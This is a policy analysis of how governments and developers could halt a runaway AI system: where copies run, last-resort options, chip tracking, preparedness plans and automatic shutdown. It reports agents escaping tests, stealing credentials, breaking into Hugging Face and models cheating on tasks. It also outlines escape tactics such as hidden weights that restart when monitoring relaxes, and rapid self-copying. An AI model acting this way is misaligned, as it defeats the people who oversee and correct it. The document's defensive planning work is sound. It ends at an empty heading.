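| Only on the developer's machines | The agents and any related models | The developer, or whoever operates the data centres | One company, or a few if it rents its machines |
| On the developer's machines, with access to other companies' systems | The agents, the stolen logins and any programs left behind | The developer and every company the agents entered | One more for each company entered |
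| Copies on rented or stolen hardware | Every copy, including inactive ones | Cloud companies, owners of hijacked machines, network operators and police | Possibly thousands, in several countries |
| Anywhere, because the weights are public | Every machine on which anyone runs the model | Everyone who has the file | Too many to count |

### The developer's own machines

Shutting down a runaway system that runs only in data centres is "relatively technically straightforward", according to Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. But a powerful system runs on many computers at once, so unplugging one would not stop it, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) reports that Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres.

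How long a shutdown takes depends on how well the developer knows what to stop. In June, Anthropic needed about five hours to withdraw two known products, while in July OpenAI needed ten days to find and stop every version of an unreleased model family. An order that named only one model could have left closely related models running.

The developer might also be unable to use its own controls. OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A system that took over the server management software could ignore commands to stop, and staff at each data centre would then have to disconnect the network or cut the power by hand.

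Gruetzemacher puts any response that disrupts no more than one data centre in his mildest class. He thinks few events would require shutting down only two or three, because a system that has spread beyond one site has probably spread much further. That seems too pessimistic for commercial models, which run at several known sites by design.

### Access to other companies' systems

Shutting down the agents stops them from making new decisions, but the logins they stole still work and any program they left on another company's server keeps running. In July, OpenAI could stop its agents, but only Hugging Face could rebuild its machines and replace its credentials.

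The response takes longer because every affected company has to find out that it has a problem. The developer can warn only the companies that appear in its logs, and each then investigates at its own pace. The delay matters less once the agents have stopped, unless they left behind a program that can spread or a copy of the model.

Axios reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft already sells businesses an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and block the credentials the agent needs. This should work well for logins that the customer manages, but another company would have to cancel any login stolen from it.

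### Copies on other hardware

Once copies run elsewhere, responders have to find them before they can shut them down. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing a system through its internet address. This could be easy if the system has reached only a few data centres, but they warn that it could be effectively impossible if the system runs on home computers or a network of hijacked devices.

A cloud company can close a rented account within minutes of identifying it. Shutting down a hijacked machine can take longer, because its owner may not know that anything is wrong and may live in a country whose police have no reason to act quickly. In the self-copying demonstration by Air and colleagues, a model spread across four countries in under three hours.

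Removing every copy of an AI takes as long as the slowest party takes to act. Suppose that 20 hosting companies each have a 95% chance of removing their copies within a day, independently of one another. The chance that all 20 succeed within the day is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

A partial shutdown may not last. If responders removed 99% of a thousand copies and the remaining ten doubled daily, there would be a thousand again in less than a week, provided the copies could still find hardware. At that rate, responders would have to remove more than half of all copies every day to make the number fall.

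Some copies might not be running. Gruetzemacher describes a scenario in which a system splits its weights into pieces and hides them on consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds signs in the news that governments are relaxing their emergency measures, it reassembles the model and restarts it. Nobody has seen this happen, and the resulting system might be extremely slow, but the scenario shows why he distinguishes containing a system from neutralising it. If officials reconnect networks when the system has only been contained, they may have to start again against a system that has learned from their first attempt.

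### Public weights

Once a developer releases a model's weights, or someone leaks them, no one can withdraw the model. A site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, which would slow down anyone who has not yet downloaded the file, but an order to the original developer would achieve nothing more.

Responders could still stop a particular runaway copy, but anyone with the model file and suitable hardware could start another, so the response has no clear end. Barnett and colleagues list two technical remedies: models that run only on specific hardware and models that users cannot retrain for dangerous purposes. They judge both to be at an early stage, and neither would help with files already in circulation. Against those files, governments have to rely mostly on making other systems harder to attack.

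### Vermeer's three last resorts

If an AI system had spread around the world and threatened people on a massive scale, a government might consider desperate measures. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work. His paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out quickly on its own.

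A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse would come from nuclear warheads detonated high above the Earth. The pulse induces sudden high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground, which can damage electronics. At its peak strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, it would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But the pulse exceeds three-quarters of that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres per detonation. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150:

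0.1 × 150,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150

The detonations would have to be spaced out so the atmosphere could recover between them, and nobody knows how long that takes. The pulse might also wreck the power grid but spare its main target, the data centres, because a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold. No other country would have to cooperate, but nuclear-armed states could mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable. Where officials know which data centres to target, cutting their power would do far less damage.

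A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the system from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

The companies that run the internet's backbone could withdraw the routing information that networks use to direct traffic. Nearly all of them would have to do so at the same time, and many are outside the United States.

Governments could instead disable the root servers of the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. Only twelve organisations operate these servers, nine based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so this option is more manageable. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day. An AI system could also use the numerical addresses directly.

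Physically disconnecting the internet would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would still travel over private links and satellites.

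Any of these methods could disrupt banking, emergency services and the control of power stations. Even if one worked completely, it would only contain the system, and people would then have to remove it without the internet. Vermeer thinks a full physical shutdown is infeasible and doubts that the other two methods would stop a capable system.

The third option is to send specialised AI against the runaway system. One type, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the runaway system needs. Another, a "hunter/killer" AI, would find and delete the system's copies. Both would have to break into computers and survive there, and the hunter would also have to defeat an opponent that adapts. The United States could launch them without permission, though they would enter computers in many other countries.

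Vermeer considers "hunter" AIs, built to hunt down a runaway system, less destructive and more likely to work than the alternatives, but still highly speculative. The restrictions that keep a hunter under human control might also make it too weak to defeat the runaway system, while a hunter without them could itself escape control. A hunter's main advantage would be computing power, because its operators could give it entire data centres while the runaway system would have to steal what it used. Gruetzemacher would use hunters mainly after containment, because they do not immediately cut off the power and networks the runaway system needs.

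Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on preventing a loss-of-control event and on planning with other countries beforehand. He based this on what would have to be true for each option to work. He did not simulate any of them or say how long each would take overall. The physical obstacles he describes are well established, but how a highly capable AI would respond is much more speculative.

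The assessment also leaves out local measures such as isolating networks or cutting power to data centres. It therefore gives no reason to doubt that an early shutdown at a developer would work, and little reason to doubt that a well-rehearsed response by several countries would.

### What a halt would require

Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed what governments would need to halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide. That is a much larger task than stopping one system, but it requires some of the same tools. The researchers graded the technology for each requirement as high if no technical obstacle remains, medium if it needs significant work, and low if no functional prototype exists. The grades do not show whether anyone has used the technology.

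| Condition | Grade in 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Track chip shipments | High | Incomplete; smugglers have diverted large numbers |
| Chips that securely report their location | Low | Optional monitoring software exists; Congress is considering a requirement for exported chips |
| Restrict or switch off chips at the data centre | High | Operators can do this at their own sites |
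| Control use through the chips themselves | Low | Proposed; Nvidia says its chips have no kill switches |
| Protect weights from theft | Medium | Cannot help with models that are already public |

Governments do not know where all the advanced chips are. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner interviews Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose team compared ways to locate chips. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all the team's criteria, which included accuracy and security.

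A ping-based check measures how long a signal takes to travel from a trusted server to a chip and back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The check can reveal that a chip is on the wrong continent, but it cannot identify the building that responders need to enter.

The proposed Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The text she quotes covers chips sent to foreign countries or transferred within them, so it would not help officials find a runaway system in an American data centre. Negotiators were considering the bill for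 the annual defence package, and on 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of chip measures in that package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could meet the requirements but put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

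Officials who knew a chip's location would still not know what it was running. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. In an emergency, officials would also need the operator's records to tell a runaway system from an ordinary customer.

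A remote off switch could save time if the operator did not respond. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that stop working without a valid licence. Versions of this technology exist, but they would need stronger protection against tampering. Countries would also have to coordinate to put the technology in all the most advanced chips. NVIDIA says its chips have no hardware tracking or kill switches and that its monitoring service is optional.

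NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that such switches create single points of failure. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the matter, but the danger is real. Anyone who took control of the licensing system, including a runaway AI, could switch off other people's computers or keep their own running. Chips without the new mechanism would also remain in use for years.

### The harm a shutdown does

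Switching off a model also takes it away from everyone who uses it properly. In June, British hospitals lost access to Fable 5, according to the MP Al Carns, and even trusted partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. In a real loss-of-control event, defenders could lose their best tool while they needed it to repair the damage.

The harm from a shutdown depends on what is shut down. OpenAI's research model had no customers, so shutting it down did very little harm to outsiders. It would be much harder to shut down a widely used model or a cloud region that hosts thousands of unrelated businesses. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure for days could cause severe supply shortages, and losing electricity could endanger people on life support. These harms would grow while responders searched for hidden copies of the model.

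This affects how quickly officials can decide. Gruetzemacher proposes that they use a severe measure only when the danger is roughly as great as the damage the measure would do. In simplified form, let p be the probability that the event is real, H the harm a shutdown would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the shutdown. Shutting down is worthwhile when

p × H > C, or p > C/H

Suppose that a shutdown would cost $2 billion and prevent $20 billion of harm. Officials should act once they are more than 10% sure that the event is real. If hospitals and banks had no backups and the cost rose to $10 billion, officials would need to be more than 50% sure, and gathering enough evidence could take days. If backups reduced the cost to $200 million, officials would only need to be more than 1% sure. A later shutdown also prevents less harm, so the amount of evidence officials need can increase while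 they collect it.

Hospitals and banks could reduce the disruption from a shutdown by keeping a second supplier's model ready or by practising how to work without AI. A second supplier helps only if its model is unaffected, so essential services also need a manual fallback. Officials could start with narrower measures, such as blocking a model from using software tools while still letting it answer questions. This would keep the model partly useful, but it would stop runaway agents only if they had no other way to act.

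### Hardening infrastructure first

A system that has spread is hard to stop, which supports the view that hardening infrastructure matters more than a late shutdown. A power company that repairs its software and keeps its most important controls off the internet has some protection before anyone detects an event or identifies its cause. The same measures give some protection against criminals, foreign governments and models whose weights are public. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* makes a similar argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Defences that could stop such a system from doing harm would work whether it was acting on its own or for a hostile state.

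Gruetzemacher argues that defenders do not have to outsmart the system if they rely on physical and mathematical limits it cannot get around. For example, robots could require regular cryptographic permission from people to keep working, enforced by hardware. He also recommends preparing supplies of food, medicine and power for a long shutdown, partly because leaders are more likely to order one if they know the country can survive it. He suggests that strong defences might deter an AI system from trying to take control, but this depends on how such a system would weigh its chances, which nobody knows.

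In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues more broadly for resilience. He expects damaging AI incidents to become routine, and draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. Jackson argues that countries that limit the damage and recover quickly will gain more from AI over time, even if others develop it first. He is mainly concerned with incidents much less severe than a national catastrophe, so his argument supports spending on resilience but does not show that resilience could replace a shutdown.

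If Perrow is right, hardening also has limits, because some failures will get past any set of defences. The agents got into Hugging Face even though it was an AI company with its own monitoring, and most organisations are probably less prepared. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Replacing old control systems across a country's hospitals, water companies and power networks would take years.

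Hardening mainly gives responders more time, because it makes it more difficult for a system to spread or do damage and so delays the point of no return. Someone still has to find the system and switch it off. If weights are already public or copies have spread widely, hardening is likely to achieve more than an additional shutdown power. But while a system remains on its developer's machines, a prompt shutdown is much cheaper than hardening and more certain to work.

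## Whether preparedness plans assume a slow and visible crisis

A shutdown works best while a runaway AI system is still on its developer's machines, so a response plan has to take effect early. Existing plans may take effect too late, because they require visible harm, a known cause and time for officials to meet. Such plans could work for a slowly rising flood but would be too slow for a system that copies itself to other machines overnight.

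Others have already made parts of this criticism. Gruetzemacher warns that some events could happen "faster than human decision cycles" and be very hard to detect in time. The Progressive's April 2026 opinion article *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* objects that California's and New York's AI laws are "designed for ongoing oversight, not crisis response". Its complaint is that a crisis plan is missing, not that an existing plan is too slow, and the Kill Switch bill introduced in July partly addresses it. Nobody appears to have checked specific plans for these assumptions, as the comparison below does.

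### Five proposals, four questions

The test covers five proposals published between 2024 and 2026. Wasil and colleagues made an early attempt to plan for AI emergencies in the United States, and Somani and colleagues wrote RAND's 2025 study of loss of control. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), deals with AI risks to national security in general. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026; first appeared November 2025) suggests how Chinese regulators could prepare. The fifth is Gruetzemacher's framework of May 2026.

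| Proposal | What starts the response | Who must notice | Time limit | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Signs that AI research is accelerating out of control | Company staff and government inspectors | 48 hours for the first steps | Covered; central to the scenario |
| Somani and colleagues | No agreed trigger yet | Mainly developers | "Rapid" containment, with no figure in the summary | Not mentioned in the summary |
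| CNAS | A significant incident | Probably AI and computing companies | None for the response | Only indirectly |
| Zhang and colleagues | A model crosses a danger threshold, or an emergency begins | Developers, evaluators and computing companies | None for the response | Covered |
| Gruetzemacher | A system is already out of control | Left to other research | None in hours; some measures are automatic | Partly |

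None of the five plans makes all three assumptions, so the criticism is too broad. Two would trigger action before any harm was visible. A more common weakness is that the plans don't specify how quickly to respond. The only response time in the table is 48 hours, which starts after someone has noticed the danger.

### What sets a response in motion

In Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, the government should act before anything has visibly gone wrong. A company is using a new model to speed up its AI research about tenfold. The model generally behaves like a helpful assistant, but its evaluators doubt they could tell if it were lying. Safety staff ask for a slowdown, but executives refuse because they fear a less careful competitor will overtake them. Wasil and colleagues want officials to step in at the first signs of runaway acceleration, because the system could surpass the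 best human scientists within days or months.

Zhang and colleagues also start early, comparing their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities at set intervals, and a model that crossed a threshold would need stronger safeguards. This approach gives no advance warning of harm that happens during the testing itself. In the July intrusion, OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of their hacking skills.

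Such thresholds also depend on companies keeping their commitments. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the 20 companies that promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks had not done so. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. This is partly why Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make these frameworks compulsory.

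The criticism fits CNAS best. It defines incident response as containing, responding to and learning from significant incidents "that materialize". It also supports adding AI to CISA's playbooks for federal agencies, whose incident-response part covers confirmed or suspected malicious activity. Agents leaving one another notes on an internal server, as OpenAI's did in May, would not obviously be covered. But CNAS deals with earlier dangers separately, by asking officials to work out beforehand which powers they could use against an emerging risk. It also warns that officials may be unable to tell whether AI was involved in an incident at all.

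Gruetzemacher's framework begins when a system is already operating outside human control, and it depends more on knowing the cause. He recommends automatic safeguards for accidental events and a ladder of increasingly severe measures for a system working against people. Responders would therefore have to know which kind of event they were facing, and he acknowledges that he has not explained how they could tell.

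In a RAND study, Somani and colleagues found no agreed threshold for an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. Until then, the timing of a response could depend on who is on duty.

### Who has to notice

All the plans that cover detection rely heavily on developers. Somani and colleagues point out that current methods consist of tests before deployment and monitoring by the developers, with little independent checking. They add that a model may behave differently when tested. CNAS expects AI companies and the firms that supply their computing power to be among the first to detect an incident.

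Wasil and colleagues try hardest to give officials their own sources of information. They propose regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the three to five leading developers, inspectors based inside the companies, and a hotline staffed by people who would recognise an AI emergency. They also relied on reports that President Biden's 2023 executive order required from developers, but President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025.

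Monthly interviews might have helped in 2026. A team at OpenAI saw agents with forbidden internet access around 26 May, so a monthly interview with a member of that team would have taken place by about 26 June, 15 days before the agents entered Hugging Face. But officials would have had to choose the right person. If ten of a company's 1,000 researchers had seen the problem and officials interviewed 20 at random, they would have had only about an 18% chance of interviewing one of the ten. These staff numbers are invented, but they show why a hotline or a resident inspector could be more useful than interviews alone.

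Zhang and colleagues propose that computing companies watch for signs that a model is copying itself. This would catch some systems that had already escaped their developer, but not a model misbehaving on its developer's own machines.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of his framework. He argues that a response should still work when detection works badly, and suggests that catastrophic events may often be much easier to detect than smaller ones, which comes close to assuming a visible crisis. A system that has just copied itself to a rented server is harder to notice than one that is disabling power networks, but responders could stop it more easily, and his "self-exfiltration window" closes before the damage becomes obvious.

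### How long officials have

Wasil and colleagues want the government, within the first 48 hours, to halt development of the dangerous system, secure its weights and convene experts in AI and national security. Elsewhere they write that officials may have only "days or weeks" to respond effectively. A 48-hour response is fast for a government but would be slow against a system that had already begun to spread. If the number of copies doubled every 12 hours, there would be 16 times as many after 48 hours.

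The same 48-hour deadline could have been fast enough in July. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that its agents had administrator access to an internal server, and it resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. A government that had known at once and met the deadline could have kept the tests from restarting, and the agents would not have returned to the internet on 8 July. However, the plan's trigger is a sudden acceleration in AI research, so an official following it would have had no particular reason to treat a compromised server as an emergency.

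Somani and colleagues recognised the problem of speed a year before the intrusion. They called for "rapid and flexible" containment measures and warned that containment could fail if detection came late. The study's published summary does not specify how fast "rapid" is. Without a time limit, such as an hour, a drill could not show whether a team had contained a system quickly enough.

CNAS discusses the speed of policymaking more than the speed of emergency response. It notes that ordinary federal rules can take two or three years, while Congress passed its main coronavirus relief law in slightly over a week. CISA's emergency directives are much faster. One issued in 2024 gave civilian agencies two days to disconnect a vulnerable product. CNAS also recommends a permanent board to investigate AI incidents. Its model for the board published findings on a 2023 breach at Microsoft almost a year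 later, so this kind of review would help only with later emergencies.

Zhang and colleagues describe the reporting deadlines in Europe and the United States but set no deadline for suspending a model. Gruetzemacher's automatic safeguards would act in accidental events without waiting for officials. His most drastic measures, such as shutting down power networks, would require "extremely high-confidence verification" and approval at the highest political level. He accepts that such confidence may not come quickly and suggests that rules may be needed for acting when the people in charge cannot be reached.

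### Models that never leave the company

In 2024, two years before the July intrusion, Wasil and colleagues built their scenario around an internally deployed model. They also noted that worried employees might not know whom to tell. Zhang and colleagues state that a company might have to suspend "public and internal access" to a dangerous model.

Gruetzemacher only partly covers internal models. His mildest class includes events that a developer can stop by itself at a single site. In his example, an agent uses a data centre's network connection to spread malicious software until someone detects and terminates it. The developer then abandons its tests of the model or moves them somewhere more secure. OpenAI faced a similar event two months later and needed ten days to find and shut down every related model, so even this class can require a good deal of preparation.

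In 2025, CNAS suggested preparing mandatory tests that would take place before a model's deployment. These tests could easily have missed OpenAI's research model, which the company never planned to release. CNAS also recommended better protection for whistleblowers, which might have brought the model to light.

More detailed plans for internal agents were possible at the time. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers be able to detect agents that misuse the company's computers, for example by starting a training run without permission. It also recommends that developers quickly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks that arise when AI speeds up AI research.

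### What planners could say in reply

Even a plan written for a slow crisis can make a fast response quicker. Chatham House, the British policy institute, says "complete improvisation is likely to be too protracted for an AI crisis" and recommends that governments prepare options in advance. Wasil and colleagues suggest preparations as simple as flowcharts and a list of whom to call at AI developers, computing companies and security agencies. A contact list saves officials as much time in a fast crisis as in a slow one.

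How much preparation helps depends on how quickly the event is detected. In the earlier example, the point of no return comes after 48 hours and detection takes 30. Cutting the remaining steps from 24 hours to 12 would shorten the whole response from 54 hours to 42, bringing it within the 48-hour limit, but it could not help if detection took 50 hours.

Exercises can be useful even when the scenario is unrealistically slow. Smith and colleagues put a week between the two turns of their RAND exercise, and players still discovered that they had no plan for a shutdown. CISA's programme for working with industry held two AI exercises in 2024, the first of which included the FBI, the National Security Agency, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. CNAS reports that both exercises shaped the information-sharing guidance CISA published in January 2025. People who have met in an exercise can probably reach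 one another faster in an emergency, though neither exercise measured this.

A second defence of slower plans is that control could erode slowly. Gruetzemacher calls this "slow capture", and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues designed their warning scale with a gradual onset in mind. An emergency team that can isolate a data centre in ten minutes would be no use against slow capture. CNAS proposes reports to Congress, initially every three months, which would be much more useful.

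The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* rejects "fast takeoff", the idea that AI's abilities could grow explosively within a short time. If this is right, governments will have years to adapt their laws as models improve. But even if AI takes decades to transform the economy, a single emergency could be over within hours. In the tests by Air and colleagues, models that were far from superhuman copied themselves to new machines in under an hour.

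These replies justify having plans for slow crises, but not relying on them in fast ones. A government could reasonably keep separate plans for each, much as it prepares differently for droughts and earthquakes.

### Whether warnings would come, and be used

The most hopeful reply is that the first serious events will be slow or clumsy enough to serve as warnings. Small failures are common. Jackson's essay for RAND lists agents that wiped companies' code and AI systems that made false accusations against people. According to CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), METR found that frontier models cheated in at least one in six of their successes on its hardest tasks.

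Warnings of this kind have sometimes prompted action. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* recounts that the first major internet worm, in 1988, was not meant to do harm but led to the creation of the first computer emergency response team. Zhang and colleagues report that after the AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators quickly restricted it at state-owned companies and government agencies. The agent had caused no catastrophe, but officials cited data security, and the national computer emergency team warned that it could delete emails and business data by misunderstanding its instructions.

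Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of the most advanced AI, think governments should not count on a clear warning. In *Will there be warning shots?*, written in August 2025 for the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that one may never come. Danger need not increase in proportion to ability. A system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, so there may be no stage at which AI is alarming but still easy to stop. People also get used to bad behaviour, and by the time an escape attempt succeeds, the public may have heard about so many failed ones that another is no longer news.

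They also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. A system clever enough to take over would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any visible disaster would probably involve a weaker one. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might conclude that the world urgently needed better AI for defence. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about pandemics. It adds that investigators might never connect the outbreak with AI, especially if the culprit had spread the work over several accounts and models.

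Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is COVID-19. Experts disagree about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the mere possibility should have been enough to end research that makes viruses more dangerous. That research largely continued. They take the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that a shock mostly helps people who have a proposal ready. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government, and the attacks gave them an opportunity, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks.

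The argument is strongest for a system that is much more capable than people and deliberately hides until it can win. Warnings from weaker systems would not show exactly how to stop such a system, and it might give no warning itself. The argument is less convincing for today's agents, which regularly fail in ways people can see and study. Preparation is worthwhile even on Yudkowsky and Soares's view, because they think warnings will be far more useful to governments that have prepared for them.

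### The response to the July warning

The July intrusion was close to the kind of event optimists hope for. It did limited damage, the agents made little effort to hide from people, and it became public. Many commentators treated it as a warning. CNAS called it one within a week, as did *AI models are escaping their cages*, an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that the hack had been just a matter of time.

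OpenAI made little use of earlier warnings. The signs that staff saw between May and early July were slow and clumsy, as optimists predict, but no one stopped the agents in time.

The public disclosure had more effect. Anthropic checked its own tests and found three break-ins at other companies, which happened because an outside contractor had mistakenly given the models internet access. OpenAI introduced its 30-minute rule, members of Congress demanded answers, and California sued. This was a much stronger response than the "collective shrug" that Yudkowsky and Soares say met earlier signs. OpenAI's technical report also traced the agents' route in detail, which is closer to NASA's investigation of the fatal Apollo 1 fire than the two might have expected. But it is harder to explain why the models behaved as they did than to trace how the agents got out.

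Other evidence fits the pessimistic view better. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington the week after the disclosure to push for a quick rollout of the company's latest model. The same week, Britain's AI Security Institute discovered that agents in its own tests had acted on the live internet without permission. The Kill Switch bill was still in committee at the end of November.

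The timing of the bills supports the lesson that Yudkowsky and Soares draw from 2001. Representative Moran's incident-reporting bill and the draft Kill Switch bill both predate OpenAI's announcement, so they were ready when the intrusion drew attention to the subject. Advance planning may therefore matter as much for passing a law after a warning as for responding during an emergency. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives a related argument for preparing for automated AI research, since a public backlash could otherwise produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans.

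*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, asks why the intrusion made such an impression when little about it was new. One likely reason is that it had an outside victim, which published its own account. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a similar point: companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm others than incidents inside their own systems, which can stay hidden. An OpenAI employee told *Time* that related incidents had "been happening for a while" internally. Governments that wait for public warnings will therefore miss many of the early, harmless incidents that would give them the most time to respond.

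The intrusion did change what some planners ask for. In July 2026, CNAS pointed out that the government had no oversight of the capabilities of internal models, which it estimated had been about two months ahead of public ones earlier in the year. It recommended extending the White House's existing AI oversight framework to powerful internal models and requiring companies to report incidents involving them. It also recommended much more funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's main source of technical expertise on AI. The center receives roughly $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for its British counterpart. These changes would address the largest gap in the 2025 plan, but CNAS still did not say how quickly the government should act after receiving a report.

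## Authority granted in advance and automatic shutdown

The main proposal for helping slow institutions keep up with fast events is to make some decisions beforehand. Lieu (2026) argues in *AI is already too powerful* that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." He points out that when the government took Anthropic's models offline in June, it had no defined risk thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that "kill switch" proposals still leave unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

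### Who or what decides

Authority granted in advance can go to a company officer, a government official or an automatic system.

| Who or what decides | Delays it can reduce | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A company officer, who may stop a run without asking executives | Internal approval; no need to wait for government | An alert that reaches the officer, and willingness to interrupt the employer's work |
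| A government official, who may order a stop when stated conditions are met | Debate among departments and the search for a legal power | A report from someone, and evidence that the conditions are met |
| A monitoring system that stops a run itself | All waiting for people | A monitor that recognises the behaviour |

None of these makes detection faster. If OpenAI's alert of 19 July had stopped the agents automatically, it would have saved about five and a half hours, but the agents had already been back on the internet for 11 days.

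A company officer can act sooner than anyone else involved, because the officer works where the system runs. The officer needs authority over restarts as well as shutdowns. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt a compromised server that had failed under the agents' activity, and resumed its hacking tests before the people in charge understood how the agents had been communicating. An officer who had to approve the restart could at least have asked what the agents had used the server for.

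The most developed proposal for giving government officials this authority is the AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown only after determining that an incident "has occurred", but another part of the bill could allow earlier action. When writing the rules on shutdown capability, the Secretary would have to consider graduated measures that apply once there is evidence of a "credible risk". A company could slow the model down, reduce its computing power, disable one ability or move essential services to an earlier version. The Secretary would not have to adopt these measures, but if the final rules included them, companies might have to start limiting a system before the government had enough evidence to order a shutdown.

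Congress has not passed even the simplest version of a shutdown law. In September 2026, the Senate blocked Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to install a way for people to shut their systems down (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the debate is misdirected. He says AI systems do not yet seize computers and become impossible to shut down, and he would rather see mandatory monitoring. He is right that monitoring comes first, but when OpenAI's monitoring tool raised a genuine alert on 27 June, staff let the run continue. Developers can still shut their systems down, which is also a reason to decide now who may do it.

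### What OpenAI plans to automate

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company is building monitoring that responds differently depending on a problem's severity, with the "end goal" of fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. For now, staff decide whether to shut a system down under the 30-minute rule.

An intermediate step would be to stop an AI agent automatically when nobody answers an alert, whereas today the agent could keep running. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes work on a system that would end an evaluation if the staff it had paged did not respond within a short time. Automatic shutdown would matter most at night and at weekends (the alert of 19 July came on a Sunday).

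OpenAI also plans to set thresholds for intervening while it trains a model. The most serious behaviour would lead to immediate containment, and lesser problems to corrections during the run or before the next one. Its coding product, Codex, already offers customers a mode in which a second model reviews actions that need special permission and can block a risky action or ask the user about it. In preliminary experiments on records from the July incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI does not say what share of harmless actions it would also have flagged, so it is hard to judge how often such a reviewer would interrupt ordinary work.

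OpenAI told two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The company also promised closer monitoring of the tools its systems use and the steps they take. Neither the public post nor Reuters' account of the letter gives a completion date or explains which problems would count as severe.

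An automatic system would also need a way to identify what to stop. On 19 July, software could have immediately suspended the access rights involved in the alert without identifying the agents responsible, but that might have interrupted every other research job that used those rights.

### How stock exchanges use automatic halts

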